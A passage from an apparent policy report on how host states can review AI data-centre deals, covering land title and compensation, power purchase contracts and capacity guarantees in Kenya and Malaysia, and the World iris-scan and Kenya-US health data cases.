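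The next step is to establish the legal status of each plot, including who can sell it, whether the state can take it, and which safeguards a state exemption has removed. An independent valuer then works out what equivalent land nearby would cost, without relying only on registered prices. Nobody can ask for consent until this is done. The request must be in the local language, and the people asked must know who the buyer is, what they will be paid and what happens if they refuse. Tenants and labourers may have no vote, but their compensation should be set out in the same document.

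Payment should be complete, and any replacement land ready for use, before the machines arrive. A family's bargaining power mostly ends when it gives up possession. Kondamma's trees were already gone while she was still visiting offices about the fifth of an acre missing for every acre taken. A family can still sue after giving up possession, but it can usually win only money.

The state loses its own leverage later, when it transfers the title. Under the sale agreements as amended in August, the state could begin to cancel an allotment if a project company failed to correct a breach within 30 days. On 26 September 2026 the registration office recorded sale deeds for 266.69 acres at Tarluvada and 159.24 at Rambilli in the names of two project companies, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026). Unless the deeds contain conditions of their own, the state would now have to go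 to court or acquire the land again to get it back. The land at Adavivaram is only leased, so the temple would still own it if the High Court ruled against the project.

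## How claims on electricity are assessed

A land deal mainly affects the people on the site, but a very large electricity customer can affect everyone on the same grid. Somebody has to build the power plants and lines that will serve it, often years before it starts operating. If it starts late or not at all, whoever promised to pay for them bears the cost, and in a country with a state-owned utility that is usually the other customers or the taxpayer.

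### The contracts

In the simplest power purchase agreement, the data centre buys directly from a wind farm or geothermal plant and pays the grid company to carry the power. If the data centre closes, the plant's owner and lenders bear the loss.

In many countries a state-controlled utility buys nearly all the electricity and resells it, so the deal takes two contracts. The utility agrees to pay the plant's owner for perhaps 20 years, and the data centre agrees to pay the utility, possibly for a much shorter period. If the data centre left after five years, the utility would still have to pay the plant's owner for another 15.

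A typical power purchase agreement has an energy charge for each unit delivered and a capacity charge for keeping the plant available. The utility usually owes the capacity charge even if it takes no electricity, because the plant's owner has a loan to repay whether or not the plant runs. Ghana signed too many such contracts, and in 2019 its finance minister said the country was paying more than half a billion dollars a year for capacity it did not use.

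A data centre also needs a connection agreement, which caps the power it may draw at any moment. The utility has to keep lines, substations and generation ready for that amount even when the data centre is half empty. If reserving capacity costs little, developers have reason to ask for more than they need.

Generating power on site avoids most of a data centre's demand on the grid. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre that would run entirely independently of Kenya's national grid. A regulator should still ask what fuel such a plant burns and whether the operator wants a backup grid connection, which would oblige the utility to hold capacity for a customer that buys almost no electricity.

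### What a regulator should ask

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| How large is the project compared with the grid? | Demand in each phase, set against the supply that is dependable at the daily peak |
| Who pays for new plants and lines? | A list of the works the project makes necessary, with the payer for each |
| Who pays if the demand does not come? | Length of the supply contract, minimum payments, deposit, parent company's guarantee |
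| Do other users lose supply or pay more? | The order of disconnection in a shortage, and the effect on everyone's bills |

When asked how large the electricity supply is, promoters usually cite installed capacity, the total all plants could produce in ideal conditions. This includes solar panels, which produce nothing in the evening, and dams, which may be low in a drought.

The costs of grid work are easy to assign when a substation serves a single campus, but harder when a strengthened line also helps a nearby town. The developer has an interest in describing as much of the work as possible as a general improvement. The regulator should decide how to divide the costs before construction, while the developer still needs its approval.

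A minimum payment protects the utility only if the company that owes it can pay. If a project company signed the contract and goes bankrupt, the utility may have nothing to claim except a building. A cash deposit or a guarantee from the parent company protects against this.

### Microsoft and G42 at Olkaria

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, the steam field from which KenGen had moved Maasai villagers. It would provide Microsoft's Azure cloud services to East Africa.

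G42 presented $1 billion as an initial investment in a package of digital projects, including a data centre with a 100 MW first phase and possible expansion to 1 GW. Press reports often combine these figures and describe the project as a $1 billion data centre needing 1 GW. Business Daily's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre* cites estimates for building such facilities that range from more than $10 million to more than $20 million per megawatt. At those prices, $1 billion might pay for the first phase, but the full campus would cost $10 billion to $20 billion or more.

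The announcement was also optimistic about power. Site Selection, a magazine for corporate investors, described a campus powered by "Kenya's 10 gigawatts of geothermal energy". That figure is roughly the size of the country's underground geothermal resource. Kenya had 940 MW of grid-connected geothermal capacity in December 2025, according to the *Biannual Energy & Petroleum Statistics Report Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026) from the country's energy regulator, the Energy and Petroleum Regulatory Authority (EPRA).

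In return, Kenya's government would use the data centre for its own services and adopt a "cloud-first" policy, according to Renewable Energy Magazine (2024). The companies said the campus would be operating within 24 months of the signing of definitive agreements. Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that by August 2025 officials and Microsoft executives knew the campus would miss its May 2026 target.

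Ruto gave his explanation in a speech in Nairobi in spring 2026. He said the data centre would take a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 MW, and that switching it on would mean cutting off power to "half the country". He used the example to argue for raising capacity to 10,000 MW by 2030.

Days later, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported a different cause, citing people familiar with the talks. According to them, Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. The talks broke down when the government could not give the guarantee at the level Microsoft wanted, and the companies might scale the project back.

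John Tanui, the senior civil servant responsible for information technology, partly confirmed this to Business Daily. He said the government could not give some guarantees because cloud customers pay for what they use and the market determines how much that is. The newspaper also reported that Microsoft wanted Kenya to bring in neighbouring countries as customers and to guarantee network connections across the region. Tanui said those were decisions for other governments. He said the state had provided only power, connectivity and security for Kenya's other data centres, including Oracle's.

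Tanui also insisted that the project had "not failed or withdrawn" (NDTV, *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*). Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, went further, saying that reporters had misread Ruto's remarks and that the project remained on course (Lusige (2026), *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies*). However, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that, as of September, nothing had been built at Olkaria and Microsoft had not said whether it would proceed. When Microsoft cut engineering jobs in Nairobi in October, it did not indicate any effect on the investment (*Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (2026)).

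### How much of Kenya's power the project would take

The answer depends on the phase and the measure. The table uses EPRA's capacity figures for December 2025. The record peak demand of 15 July 2026 comes from The Standard's *KenGen cuts dividend by 16pc per share as profit stagnates* (2026), and the electricity generated in the year to June 2026 comes from Radio Generation's *Kenya power demand hits five-year high as peak load tops 2,500MW*.

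| Measure | First phase, 100 MW | Full plan, 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Share of installed grid capacity (3,193 MW) | 3 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Share of peak demand (2,549 MW) | 4 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Share of usable geothermal capacity (876 MW) | 11 per cent | 114 per cent |
| Share of a year's generation (15,693 GWh), at constant full power | 6 per cent | 56 per cent |

Ruto's remark about half the country is therefore close to the truth for the full plan but far from it for the first phase, the only part the companies intended to open by 2026.

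Even 100 MW matters in the evening, when Kenyan demand peaks between seven and nine o'clock. Kenya had 3,082 MW of usable capacity in December, but only 2,446 MW without solar and wind. That is less than July's record demand, so the grid has little or no spare capacity on a windless evening.

Late at night, demand drops, and geothermal operators sometimes release steam into the air because nobody needs the power. Kenya's usable geothermal plant could produce about 7,700 GWh a year at full output, but it produced 6,421 GWh in the year to June 2026. Some of the difference is unavoidable maintenance, but a 100 MW data centre running constantly would use 876 GWh a year and could get much of that from steam that now goes to waste. A regulator could reasonably have approved the first phase on condition that the data centre's operator brought batteries or its own generation for the evening.

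The dispute over payments, rather than the amount of power available, therefore explains why the first phase stalled. Officials also told Semafor anonymously that the technology ministry had asked the Treasury for funding but had not received approval. These accounts rely largely on unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to blame the other side. Ruto had reasons to stress electricity, because he was promoting a $38 billion plan for energy and other infrastructure and hopes for re-election next year. Payment and power could still both have been real problems. Microsoft may have wanted a guarantee large enough to justify a campus that Kenya could not yet power.

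### What a purchase guarantee could cost

A capacity guarantee is a promise to buy, or pay for, a fixed amount of a project's output each year. Nobody has published the amount Microsoft asked for, so the guarantee in this example is invented. Suppose Kenya had promised to buy $100 million of computing capacity a year for ten years. That would return $1 billion to the investors, without interest or profit. Kenya's budget for 2025/26 was about 4.3 trillion shillings, or $33 billion.

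$100 million ÷ $33 billion ≈ 0.3 per cent of the budget each year

$100 million × 10 years = $1 billion, about 3 per cent of one year's budget

The cost to the public depends on how much of the capacity ministries and public bodies use. If they used all of it, the state would have bought a service it perhaps needed anyway. If they used 30 per cent, it would pay $70 million a year for unused capacity, or $700 million over the ten years. A guarantee on the same terms for a $15 billion campus would cost $1.5 billion a year, around 4.5 per cent of the budget. If the contract set the price in dollars, a fall in the shilling would raise all these costs in shillings.

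Companies ask for such guarantees because they doubt there will be enough customers. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* argues, without citing sources, that local businesses alone could not justify a facility of this size and that lenders to riskier countries increasingly insist on guaranteed revenue. It adds that large cloud companies do not usually ask host governments to guarantee purchases. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa, which has a larger commercial market. Smaller projects have also gone ahead in Kenya, including a 44 MW data centre that Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, has been building at Tatu City near Nairobi.

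### Why a guarantee can count as public debt

Government statisticians normally separate debt, which the state already owes, from contingent liabilities, which it will owe only if something happens. A promise to make up the difference if ministries buy too little starts as a contingent liability, so a minister can sign one without adding to the headline debt figure.

A contract that makes the state pay a fixed sum every year, whether or not it uses the service, resembles buying the building in instalments. Under the European Union's accounting rules for public-private partnerships, which do not bind Kenya but are unusually clear, the asset stays off the government's books only if the private partner carries the construction risk and either the risk of low demand or the risk that the service is unavailable. Under a purchase guarantee, the state takes on the demand risk. The project may still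 stay off the books if the state pays only while the machines are running, because the company then carries the availability risk. If the state pays regardless, the project counts as public debt.

Lenders often treat a state's promise to pay like the state's own debt, since a bank may lend to a project company only because of that promise. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank include state-guaranteed debt when they assess whether a poor country can pay its creditors, and they test what would happen if other hidden commitments fell due. Kenya's Treasury had reason to be careful, because the country's debt is already above the target in its own law, 55 per cent of national output in present-value terms.

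A legislature can require the finance ministry to publish the most the state could owe under each guarantee, an estimate of the likely cost, and the date the guarantee ends. The legislature doesn't need to see the company's confidential prices to do this.

### How Malaysia bills reserved power

Malaysia is making data centres pay for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use, just as Microsoft wanted Kenya to pay for computing capacity whether or not the country used it. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in November 2026 that an operator that books 100 MW and uses 50 MW will also be billed for the unused 50 MW (The Vanguard USA, 2026, citing Malaysia's national news agency).

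In June 2025 data centres in Malaysia were using 603 MW, although they had declared a maximum demand of 1,276 MW. Under the new rule, they would have been billed for the other 673 MW. Malaysiakini's *Memanfaatkan limpahan ekonomi dari pusat data*, an opinion article in Malay, cites these figures from a parliamentary answer and points out that the gap need not mean speculation, because new data centres normally fill up in stages. But the country's Energy Commission has identified possible speculative applications. The government has also raised the charge for connecting large loads, to discourage companies from requesting more power than they need.

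Billing companies for reserved power penalises those that hold capacity to sell their place in the queue, but also those whose customers arrive slowly. A regulator could reduce the second effect by agreeing with each operator a timetable that raises the reserved amount as new halls open, and billing only for shortfalls against it. Neither version recovers money from a bankrupt company, so deposits matter as well.

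The rule also helps with planning. By August 2026 Malaysia had approved 12.3 GW of supply for data centre projects, while projections put their maximum demand at 8.39 GW in 2030. The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* gives a newer energy ministry forecast, in which data centres make up 21 per cent of a total demand of 49.8 GW by 2050, or about 10.5 GW. Malaysia therefore seems to have already approved more than it expects data centres to need in 2050. The energy minister has given a much higher projection, 31 per cent of the country's electricity by 2035, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). The forecasts may measure different things, but a utility that built for the highest could end up with unused plants.

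BMI, a research firm, expects new data centres in Johor to take 18 per cent of Peninsular Malaysia's electricity by 2031, up from 6 per cent in 2026. This would use more than 90 per cent of the expected increase in generation, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). BMI thinks grid connections could be a worse bottleneck than power plants, because major upgrades take five to ten years. Malaysia now requires new operators to show that they have their own power and water supplies before they connect.

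The government also plans a separate wholesale market for large users, to protect the supply to households and factories, and "user-pays" prices, though it has not yet set the rates. These measures could keep data centres' costs off other people's bills, as long as the operators stay. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reports a warning that some operators make only short commitments, which could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and lines.

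### Does a large buyer make new power plants affordable?

The argument for welcoming a large buyer is good in principle, especially for geothermal power, because most of the cost is in drilling and construction. Consider a hypothetical 100 MW plant with fixed costs of $50 million a year. Those costs come to 11.4 cents per kilowatt-hour if the plant runs at half its capacity, but only 6.3 cents if it runs at 90 per cent. A data centre that buys at night can therefore lower the average cost for everybody. This has happened on a small scale in Kenya, where EPRA, quoted in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), attributed part of last year's rise in geothermal output to higher night-time demand, which reduced the venting of steam.

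The cheapest plants do not always meet new demand, however. In the second half of 2025 Kenya generated or imported 596 GWh more than a year earlier. Geothermal plants supplied 263 GWh of the increase and imports 187 GWh, but plants burning oil supplied 138 GWh, nearly a quarter. Kenyan electricity bills include a fuel charge that rises when those plants run more. If a large data centre opened before the geothermal plants meant for it, other customers would probably pay more for some years.

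Other customers might also lose supply. Kenyan customers had an average of 3.91 interruptions a month in the year to June 2026, up from 3.67, according to Radio Generation's *Power blackouts hit five-year high as outages last longer*. The article gives 13.16 hours as the average time without power over the year, but that is the average of its monthly figures, which add up to about 158 hours. Many of these outages may be caused by weak distribution lines rather than a lack of generation, and connecting a data centre directly to the high-voltage grid would not repair those lines.

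The new plants may also take longer than politicians promise. EPRA recorded no new grid-connected plant in the second half of 2025. Four projects that KenGen lists as under way total about 173 MW, and the company hopes to add about 5,540 MW by 2034. Meeting Ruto's target would require almost 7,000 MW by 2030.

After China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, many miners moved to Ethiopia, where the state utility sold them cheap hydropower for dollars, which the country badly needed. Industry estimates put the miners' demand at around 600 MW by the end of 2024. In 2025, when about half of Ethiopians still had no electricity at home, the utility's chief executive said it had no capacity left for new miners.

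The miners gave Ethiopia income from power it could not yet deliver to its own people because it lacked the lines to reach them. They did not make its largest dam affordable, since the government began the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011, years before they arrived, and paid for it mostly with domestic money. Ethiopia could reclaim its power more easily than a country that had signed a long contract with a cloud company, because mining machines are easier to move than a data centre and their owners can switch them off at the evening peak. Power that Ethiopia sells to miners is not available for export. This affects Kenya, which imported 12 per cent of its electricity from Ethiopia and Uganda in the second half of 2025.

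A large buyer makes a new plant affordable when it commits for the full term of the plant's loan and its own income does not depend on the state that is supposed to benefit. At Olkaria, it was doubtful that the buyer's income would be independent of the state. If the utility had ordered a geothermal plant because Microsoft had agreed to buy the power, and Microsoft had built its data centre because the government had agreed to buy computing capacity, Kenyan taxpayers would have been backing both investments. The utility can reduce this risk by signing with the power producer only after the data centre's parent company has guaranteed the data centre's payments.

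## How acquisitions of data are reviewed

A company can copy data without any official noticing, whereas a data centre developer has to ask officials for a site and a grid connection. If there is a contract, it is often for a service, such as software for a ministry, with the right to use the data in a later clause. Foreign investment screening rarely applies because no shares change hands.

Mistakes are also harder to correct with data than with land, because a court can return a field but can't be certain that a company has destroyed every copy of a dataset. If the company has already trained a model on the data, deleting the files leaves the model unchanged. Reviewers therefore need to act before the transfer. Most of their powers come from data protection law, which covers only personal data (information about an identifiable person). Maps, old newspapers and crop statistics mostly fall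 outside it, however useful they are for training.

### The available checks

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, a company must register with the regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), before it handles personal data. It registers as a controller if it decides what the data are for, and as a processor if it handles them on someone else's behalf. Registration identifies the company to the regulator, but officials mainly check its founding documents and accounts.

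Before a company uses personal data in a risky way, such as scanning faces, it has to write a data protection impact assessment. This describes what the company will collect and why, whether it could manage with less, what could happen to the people concerned and how it will protect them. Because the company writes the assessment itself, the check depends on a regulator with enough expert staff to recognise a bad one.

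The Kenyan act requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and a company needs it separately for each purpose. Someone who agrees to an eye scan to open an account has not agreed to let the company train software on the image. Consent can still be a weak safeguard, because few people can judge what a company might do with their data in ten years.

For transfers abroad, a regulator usually considers whether the destination country protects data adequately, or whether the company has promised enough protection by contract. Governments can also recognise a whole country's protection as adequate. Msafiri, in *Kassait wins global privacy award*, reports that Kenya and the European Union are moving towards recognising each other's protection as adequate, which would make Kenya the first African country with such an arrangement. Companies could then generally send data between the two without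 separate approval, and the regulator would lose a chance to review individual deals.

Acquisitions of government-held data may also go through procurement review. A public tender produces documents that auditors and losing bidders can examine. But a developer that offers its software free may avoid a tender, because the government spends nothing. Procurement rules could require a tender in these cases by treating access to data as a form of payment.

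The last check is the contract, which can state whether the company may train models on the data, whether it may use those models for other customers, when it must delete the data and who will verify the deletion. Regulators can impose similar terms after a violation. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete pictures it should no longer have held and the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. If a company has to delete only the data, it keeps most of the benefit through the models it trained.

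### World's iris scans in Kenya

World, formerly Worldcoin, uses a device called the Orb to scan people's irises and gives each person a digital credential showing that they are a unique human. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World. World does not make language models, but in Kenya it bought sensitive data directly, giving people who agreed to a scan cryptocurrency tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50.

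The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US)* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a regulator, the ODPC, tried to stop a company. In March 2022 the ODPC discovered that Tools for Humanity was collecting Kenyans' data and sending them abroad, and asked for its legal grounds. The company replied that its project had two phases and called the first a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". The name suggests that the company wanted the early scans partly to train its own software.

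In June 2022 the company submitted an impact assessment. The regulator found it unclear on consent, contracts and the legal basis for the scans, and told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it had shown a lawful basis. The company paused Orb sign-ups but kept its app running. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that the company would process sensitive data despite the directive.

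The next day, the ODPC issued a registration certificate to the company's German subsidiary. It registered the American parent the following April, after receiving an income statement. The officials handling the registrations apparently checked whether the forms were complete, while their colleagues argued with the same companies about whether the scans were legal. A registration certificate is therefore poor evidence that a regulator has approved what a company does.

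In May 2023 the ODPC told both companies to stop collecting sensitive data and to prove that people had given valid consent. The companies replied that facial images were not sensitive and that the people operating the Orbs did not count as data processors. Large-scale scanning continued in July. The government suspended World's operations in August, more than 16 months after the regulator first noticed the project. The ODPC cancelled both companies' registrations in September.

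Katiba Institute, a group that campaigns for constitutional rights, and four other organisations took the companies to court. World's lawyers objected that the organisations should have gone to the regulator first and could have asked it to investigate. Platinum De Plus, which marketed Worldcoin in Kenya, argued that the organisations had no standing because the act lets only the people whose data are at stake complain to the regulator. The judge, Roselyne Aburili, agreed that only those people can complain, but ruled that the organisations could therefore come straight to court, since they had no access to the complaints procedure. The ruling gives outsiders a way to challenge data deals, which the act itself does not.

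On 5 May 2025 the judge ruled that the scans had violated Kenyans' constitutional right to privacy. The companies had argued that participation was voluntary and that they had submitted an impact assessment. She found the assessment inadequate. She also found the consent invalid, because people might have felt they had to agree to get the tokens, and agents had installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. Finally, she found that the companies had sent data abroad without showing that it would be protected there.

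The ruling prohibits iris scanning without a proper impact assessment or with consent bought with cryptocurrency, but it does not ban World from Kenya. The judge ordered the companies to destroy the data within seven days under the regulator's supervision. She declined to order the government to write the guidelines on the commercial use of personal data that the act calls for. She accepted that officials were working on them and that the act needed amending.

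### Was the data deleted?

The ODPC confirmed the deletion on 20 January 2026, eight months after the court's deadline. Capital News' *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026) reports that, after a compliance audit, the regulator said Tools for Humanity had deleted all biometric data collected from Kenyans. The article does not explain how the auditors ruled out other copies.

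Sources differ on where World stored the data. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says they were on Amazon's servers in South Africa, while the newspaper Nation mentions servers in Germany and other countries. Both may be right, but an auditor needs a complete list of storage sites before checking whether any data remain.

The court's orders also do not cover software. If the company used Kenyan scans to improve its iris recognition during the machine learning phase, it could have deleted every image, as ordered, and kept the improvement. The orders have no terms like those American regulators imposed on Everalbum.

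Deletion can also conflict with enforcement, because an authority may need the data to prove an offence. In *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (High Court of Kenya, 2024), the regulator asked for an order that the companies preserve the data. One way to satisfy both the regulator and the people in the dataset, who want it deleted, would be to seal a copy with the court and destroy the rest.

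Colombia's order required stricter proof of deletion than Kenya's. ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia* reports that the country's data protection authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, closed World's iris-scanning operation there and that the companies can no longer appeal the decision. An independent body must certify the deletion and supply technical evidence. In Kenya, the regulator supervised the deletion and announced the result itself.

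The Colombian authority also rejected a defence that other companies are likely to use. World argued that its iris data were no longer personal because it converted each iris into a code, encrypted the code and split it among several systems. The authority replied that the data stay personal as long as the system can use them to identify someone. Colombian law covers any company that handles data about people in the country, even if the company has no office there.

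World has told Kenya that it would like to return under revised terms. When it does, it will probably deal with a different regulator. The Rio Times' *Kenya Nominates New Data Privacy Chief* (2026) reports that President William Ruto has nominated Lydia Chelagat to replace Immaculate Kassait as data commissioner, subject to Parliament's approval. Ruto also promotes foreign technology deals, which the commissioner will review.

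### Deals for data that governments hold

The World case became public partly because people queued in the streets to have their eyes scanned. The public is less likely to notice when a ministry gives a developer access to its records. In one of the best-documented examples, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind access to about 1.6 million patients' records in 2015 to test an app for detecting kidney injury. A journalist revealed the scale of the transfer in 2016, and in 2017 the UK data protection regulator found that the trust had not told patients enough about it.

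Comparable records from poorer countries are hard to find. Anthropic has a partnership with the government of Rwanda, and public accounts of it mention training for Rwandans and better public services. A researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, quoted by the news site iAfrica, criticises the agreement as an easy way for Anthropic to have somebody else bear the cost of getting people to adopt its product. That criticism concerns dependence on a supplier and does not show that Anthropic has received Rwandan public records, so the partnership should not be counted as an acquisition of data on this evidence.

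A Rwandan reviewer would still want to know what happens to the text officials type in. If a nurse pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot for a summary, the notes leave the clinic, even though nobody has signed an agreement to share medical records. AI developers' standard terms for business customers generally rule out training on customers' inputs by default, but the terms for free or personal accounts may differ. So the reviewer has to check which type of account officials actually use, as well as the contract.

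Nigeria chose a domestic company, Awarri, to build a language model for Nigerian languages with government support, but the data could still be sent abroad. According to iAfrica, Awarri is among many African AI projects that have not disclosed the infrastructure they run on. Adeola Bojuwoye of the non-profit Digital Impact Alliance says this makes their dependence on Western companies hard to measure. If a local company processes its data on an American cloud, its transfers abroad may need the same review as a foreign company's.

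A government could answer most of these questions by publishing the data terms of each agreement without the prices. Those terms, which are not trade secrets in the ordinary sense, would need to list the datasets, the companies with access, where those companies keep the data, whether they may train models on it, and what happens when the contract ends.

### Kenya's health agreement with the United States

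The nearest recent test of a bulk transfer is a five-year health agreement that the governments of Kenya and the United States signed on 4 December 2025. The US would provide up to $1.6 billion and Kenya $850 million. The agreement covers HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, disease surveillance and digital health systems, and it provides for sharing health data. US officials describe the purpose as monitoring disease. No AI developer was involved, but the agreement is a useful test because a developer's contract with a health ministry would raise much the same objections.

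The Consumers Federation of Kenya (COFEK) went to court within days. According to Africanews' *Kenyan court halts rollout of $1.6bn health deal with the United States* (2025), it argued that the government had never consulted the public and that the deal breached four sets of rules on health and personal data. Judge Bahati Mwamuye suspended the parts that involved transferring medical or other sensitive health data. Africanews' *Court suspends Kenya-U.S. $2.5 billion health cooperation deal* (2025) quotes COFEK as saying that the harm from a transfer would be "permanent and irreversible", because no Kenyan court or regulator could recall the data.

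Both governments said that Kenyans had no reason to worry. Aden Duale, the health minister, promised that Kenya would share only anonymised and aggregated data, always under Kenyan supervision. An aggregated figure is a total, such as the number of malaria cases in a county in March. An anonymised record still describes one person, with the name removed, and a birth date, a village and a rare illness may be enough to identify them. Sharing only totals would remove most of the objection, but the risk of sharing records depends heavily on which details stay in them.

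Almost a year later, the public still could not tell which it was. *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Carla Benini, the acting head of the US embassy, said on 25 November 2026 that the data were anonymised and that "there should not be any data privacy concerns". Her reported remarks did not specify which details Kenya collects or who receives them.

Son Dakika's *ABD-Kenya Sağlık Anlaşması Askıya Alındı* reports that the US embassy put the agreement on hold in February pending the court's ruling, while American support for Kenyan health care continued through other channels. COFEK then settled with the government and asked to withdraw. Katiba Institute objected, and according to Radio Generation's *High Court blocks withdrawal of Kenya–US health data case*, Justice Patricia Nyaundi refused to let the case end by private agreement because the constitutional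 questions concerned the whole public. Her refusal makes it harder for a government to end a challenge by satisfying whoever brought it.

In May 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the order that had blocked the agreement, and it published its reasons in October. allAfrica reports that the judges thought patients who depended on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment might die if the programme stopped, and that this outweighed the risks of letting it proceed. They did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional. Kamau (2026), in *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect*, reports that the Treasury confirmed the deal on 8 June, about four weeks after the court lifted the order.

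Both sides described an irreversible harm, and the appeal judges reasonably ranked deaths above a loss of privacy. But the two harms conflicted largely because one agreement covered both medicine and data. A court that kept the data sharing frozen but allowed the funding would have avoided both, unless Washington made the funding conditional on the data. Ministries negotiating with an AI developer can avoid this by putting the service and the data in separate contracts, so that a judge can suspend one without the other.

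Other governments face the same choice. Swissinfo's *Un tribunal de Kenia levanta el bloqueo sobre un acuerdo de salud* (2026), an article by the Spanish news agency EFE, reports similar American health agreements with at least 36 countries, 25 of them in Africa. iAfrica reports that Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia recently rejected US-linked agreements that would have moved citizens' health data abroad. But Nigeria signed a health agreement with the United States in December 2025, so it may have refused only the data terms.

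Kenyan courts can also force the government to publish its agreements. On 26 November 2026 Justice Nyaundi ruled on another joint project, an Ebola quarantine centre at a Kenyan military base. According to Africanews' *US-backed Ebola quarantine centre violated constitution, Kenyan court rules* (2026), she found that the government had broken the constitution by allowing construction without public participation, and gave it 45 days to disclose its agreements with the United States. A similar order in a data case would let outsiders check the claim that the data are anonymous.

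### Countries that control data going out

The United States does not accept anonymisation as a sufficient safeguard when data about Americans go to a recipient in China. Morgan Lewis lists the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data among the national security measures that now affect data-centre projects. The rule took effect in April 2025 and covers transactions with six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and with people and companies linked to them. It applies once a company provides data on more than a set number of Americans within 12 months.

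| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as iris scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Names or similar identifiers linked to other identifiers | 100,000 people |

Above these thresholds, a company may not sell the data to a covered buyer. It may sign employment, supplier or investment agreements that give covered people access to the data only if it follows set security requirements, and it may not sign such agreements for genetic data. The rule still applies if the data are anonymised or encrypted. An American company that sells such data to a buyer in any other foreign country must prohibit the buyer by contract from passing them on to a country of concern.

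If Kenya had a rule identical to the American one and had named the United States as a country of concern, World would have crossed the biometric threshold with its 1,001st scan. The health agreement, whose programmes serve about 1.4 million people, would have crossed the threshold for health records if it shared anonymised records rather than totals. The comparison is only partly fair, because the American rule is aimed at adversaries and exempts the US government's official business, and Kenya regards the United States as a partner.

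China reviews data exports to every country. Under rules relaxed in March 2024, a company needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration of China before it sends abroad any data that the state classes as important. It also needs one to export the personal data of more than a million people in a year, or the sensitive personal data of more than 10,000. Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any amount of personal data, except in some exempt routine transfers. Other companies can often make smaller transfers with a standard contract or a certificate.

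The American and Chinese systems both base a company's duties on how much data it sends out of the country, much as a megawatt threshold bases them on the size of a data centre. The duties apply whoever owns the company and whatever the contract is called. This approach would suit a host state whose regulator is too small to read every agreement, because it could concentrate on the largest transfers. But a threshold depends on companies counting honestly, and the American and Chinese governments can punish dishonest counting more easily than most host states can.

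### The draft AI policies

Since January 2025 Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released draft AI policies that treat dependence on American technology companies, mainly Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, as a threat to the countries' security and sovereignty, according to iAfrica. South Africa reached the same conclusion in a draft, but withdrew it in April 2026 because AI tools that officials had used to help write it had invented some of its citations.

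Draft policies do not bind developers. Their effect depends on whether ministries later change their contracts and legislatures change the law. Still, the drafts show what governments may ask for, including data sovereignty, local talent and better terms from foreign suppliers. Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, thinks African governments can gain stronger control over sensitive data, better procurement rules and clearer accountability for foreign providers, though she does not expect them to become independent of global suppliers.

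Bojuwoye says that governments without enough computing capacity are leaning towards a "segmented" arrangement, in which data are stored at home but processed abroad by a foreign provider. This protects a country from losing its only copy. It does less for privacy, because the provider must be able to read the data, at least briefly, to process them. Building a national data centre does not necessarily make a country self-reliant. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute describes North African countries that built their own but had an outside company manage them, which left the countries dependent on that company's technology.

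### Would strict rules keep languages out?

Developers and some researchers warn that strict rules could harm the people they are meant to protect. AI models learn mainly from text on the internet, where languages such as Hausa, Amharic or Khmer are rare compared with English. Much of the other material in these languages is in the archives of broadcasters, courts, schools and ministries. If a developer needs a permit for each archive, it may leave the language out, and speakers will get worse translations, worse medical advice and voice software that doesn't recognize their speech. Small local developers may suffer most because they can't afford the lawyers.

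The argument is strong for newspapers and radio broadcasts and weak for medical files or eye scans, which a developer hardly needs to teach a model a language. Host states can therefore open up media archives and still restrict personal data. A ministry with a large archive in a language that few others have recorded can also bargain, because developers can't easily get that material elsewhere. It can ask for payment, free use by local schools and companies, or a copy of the finished model.

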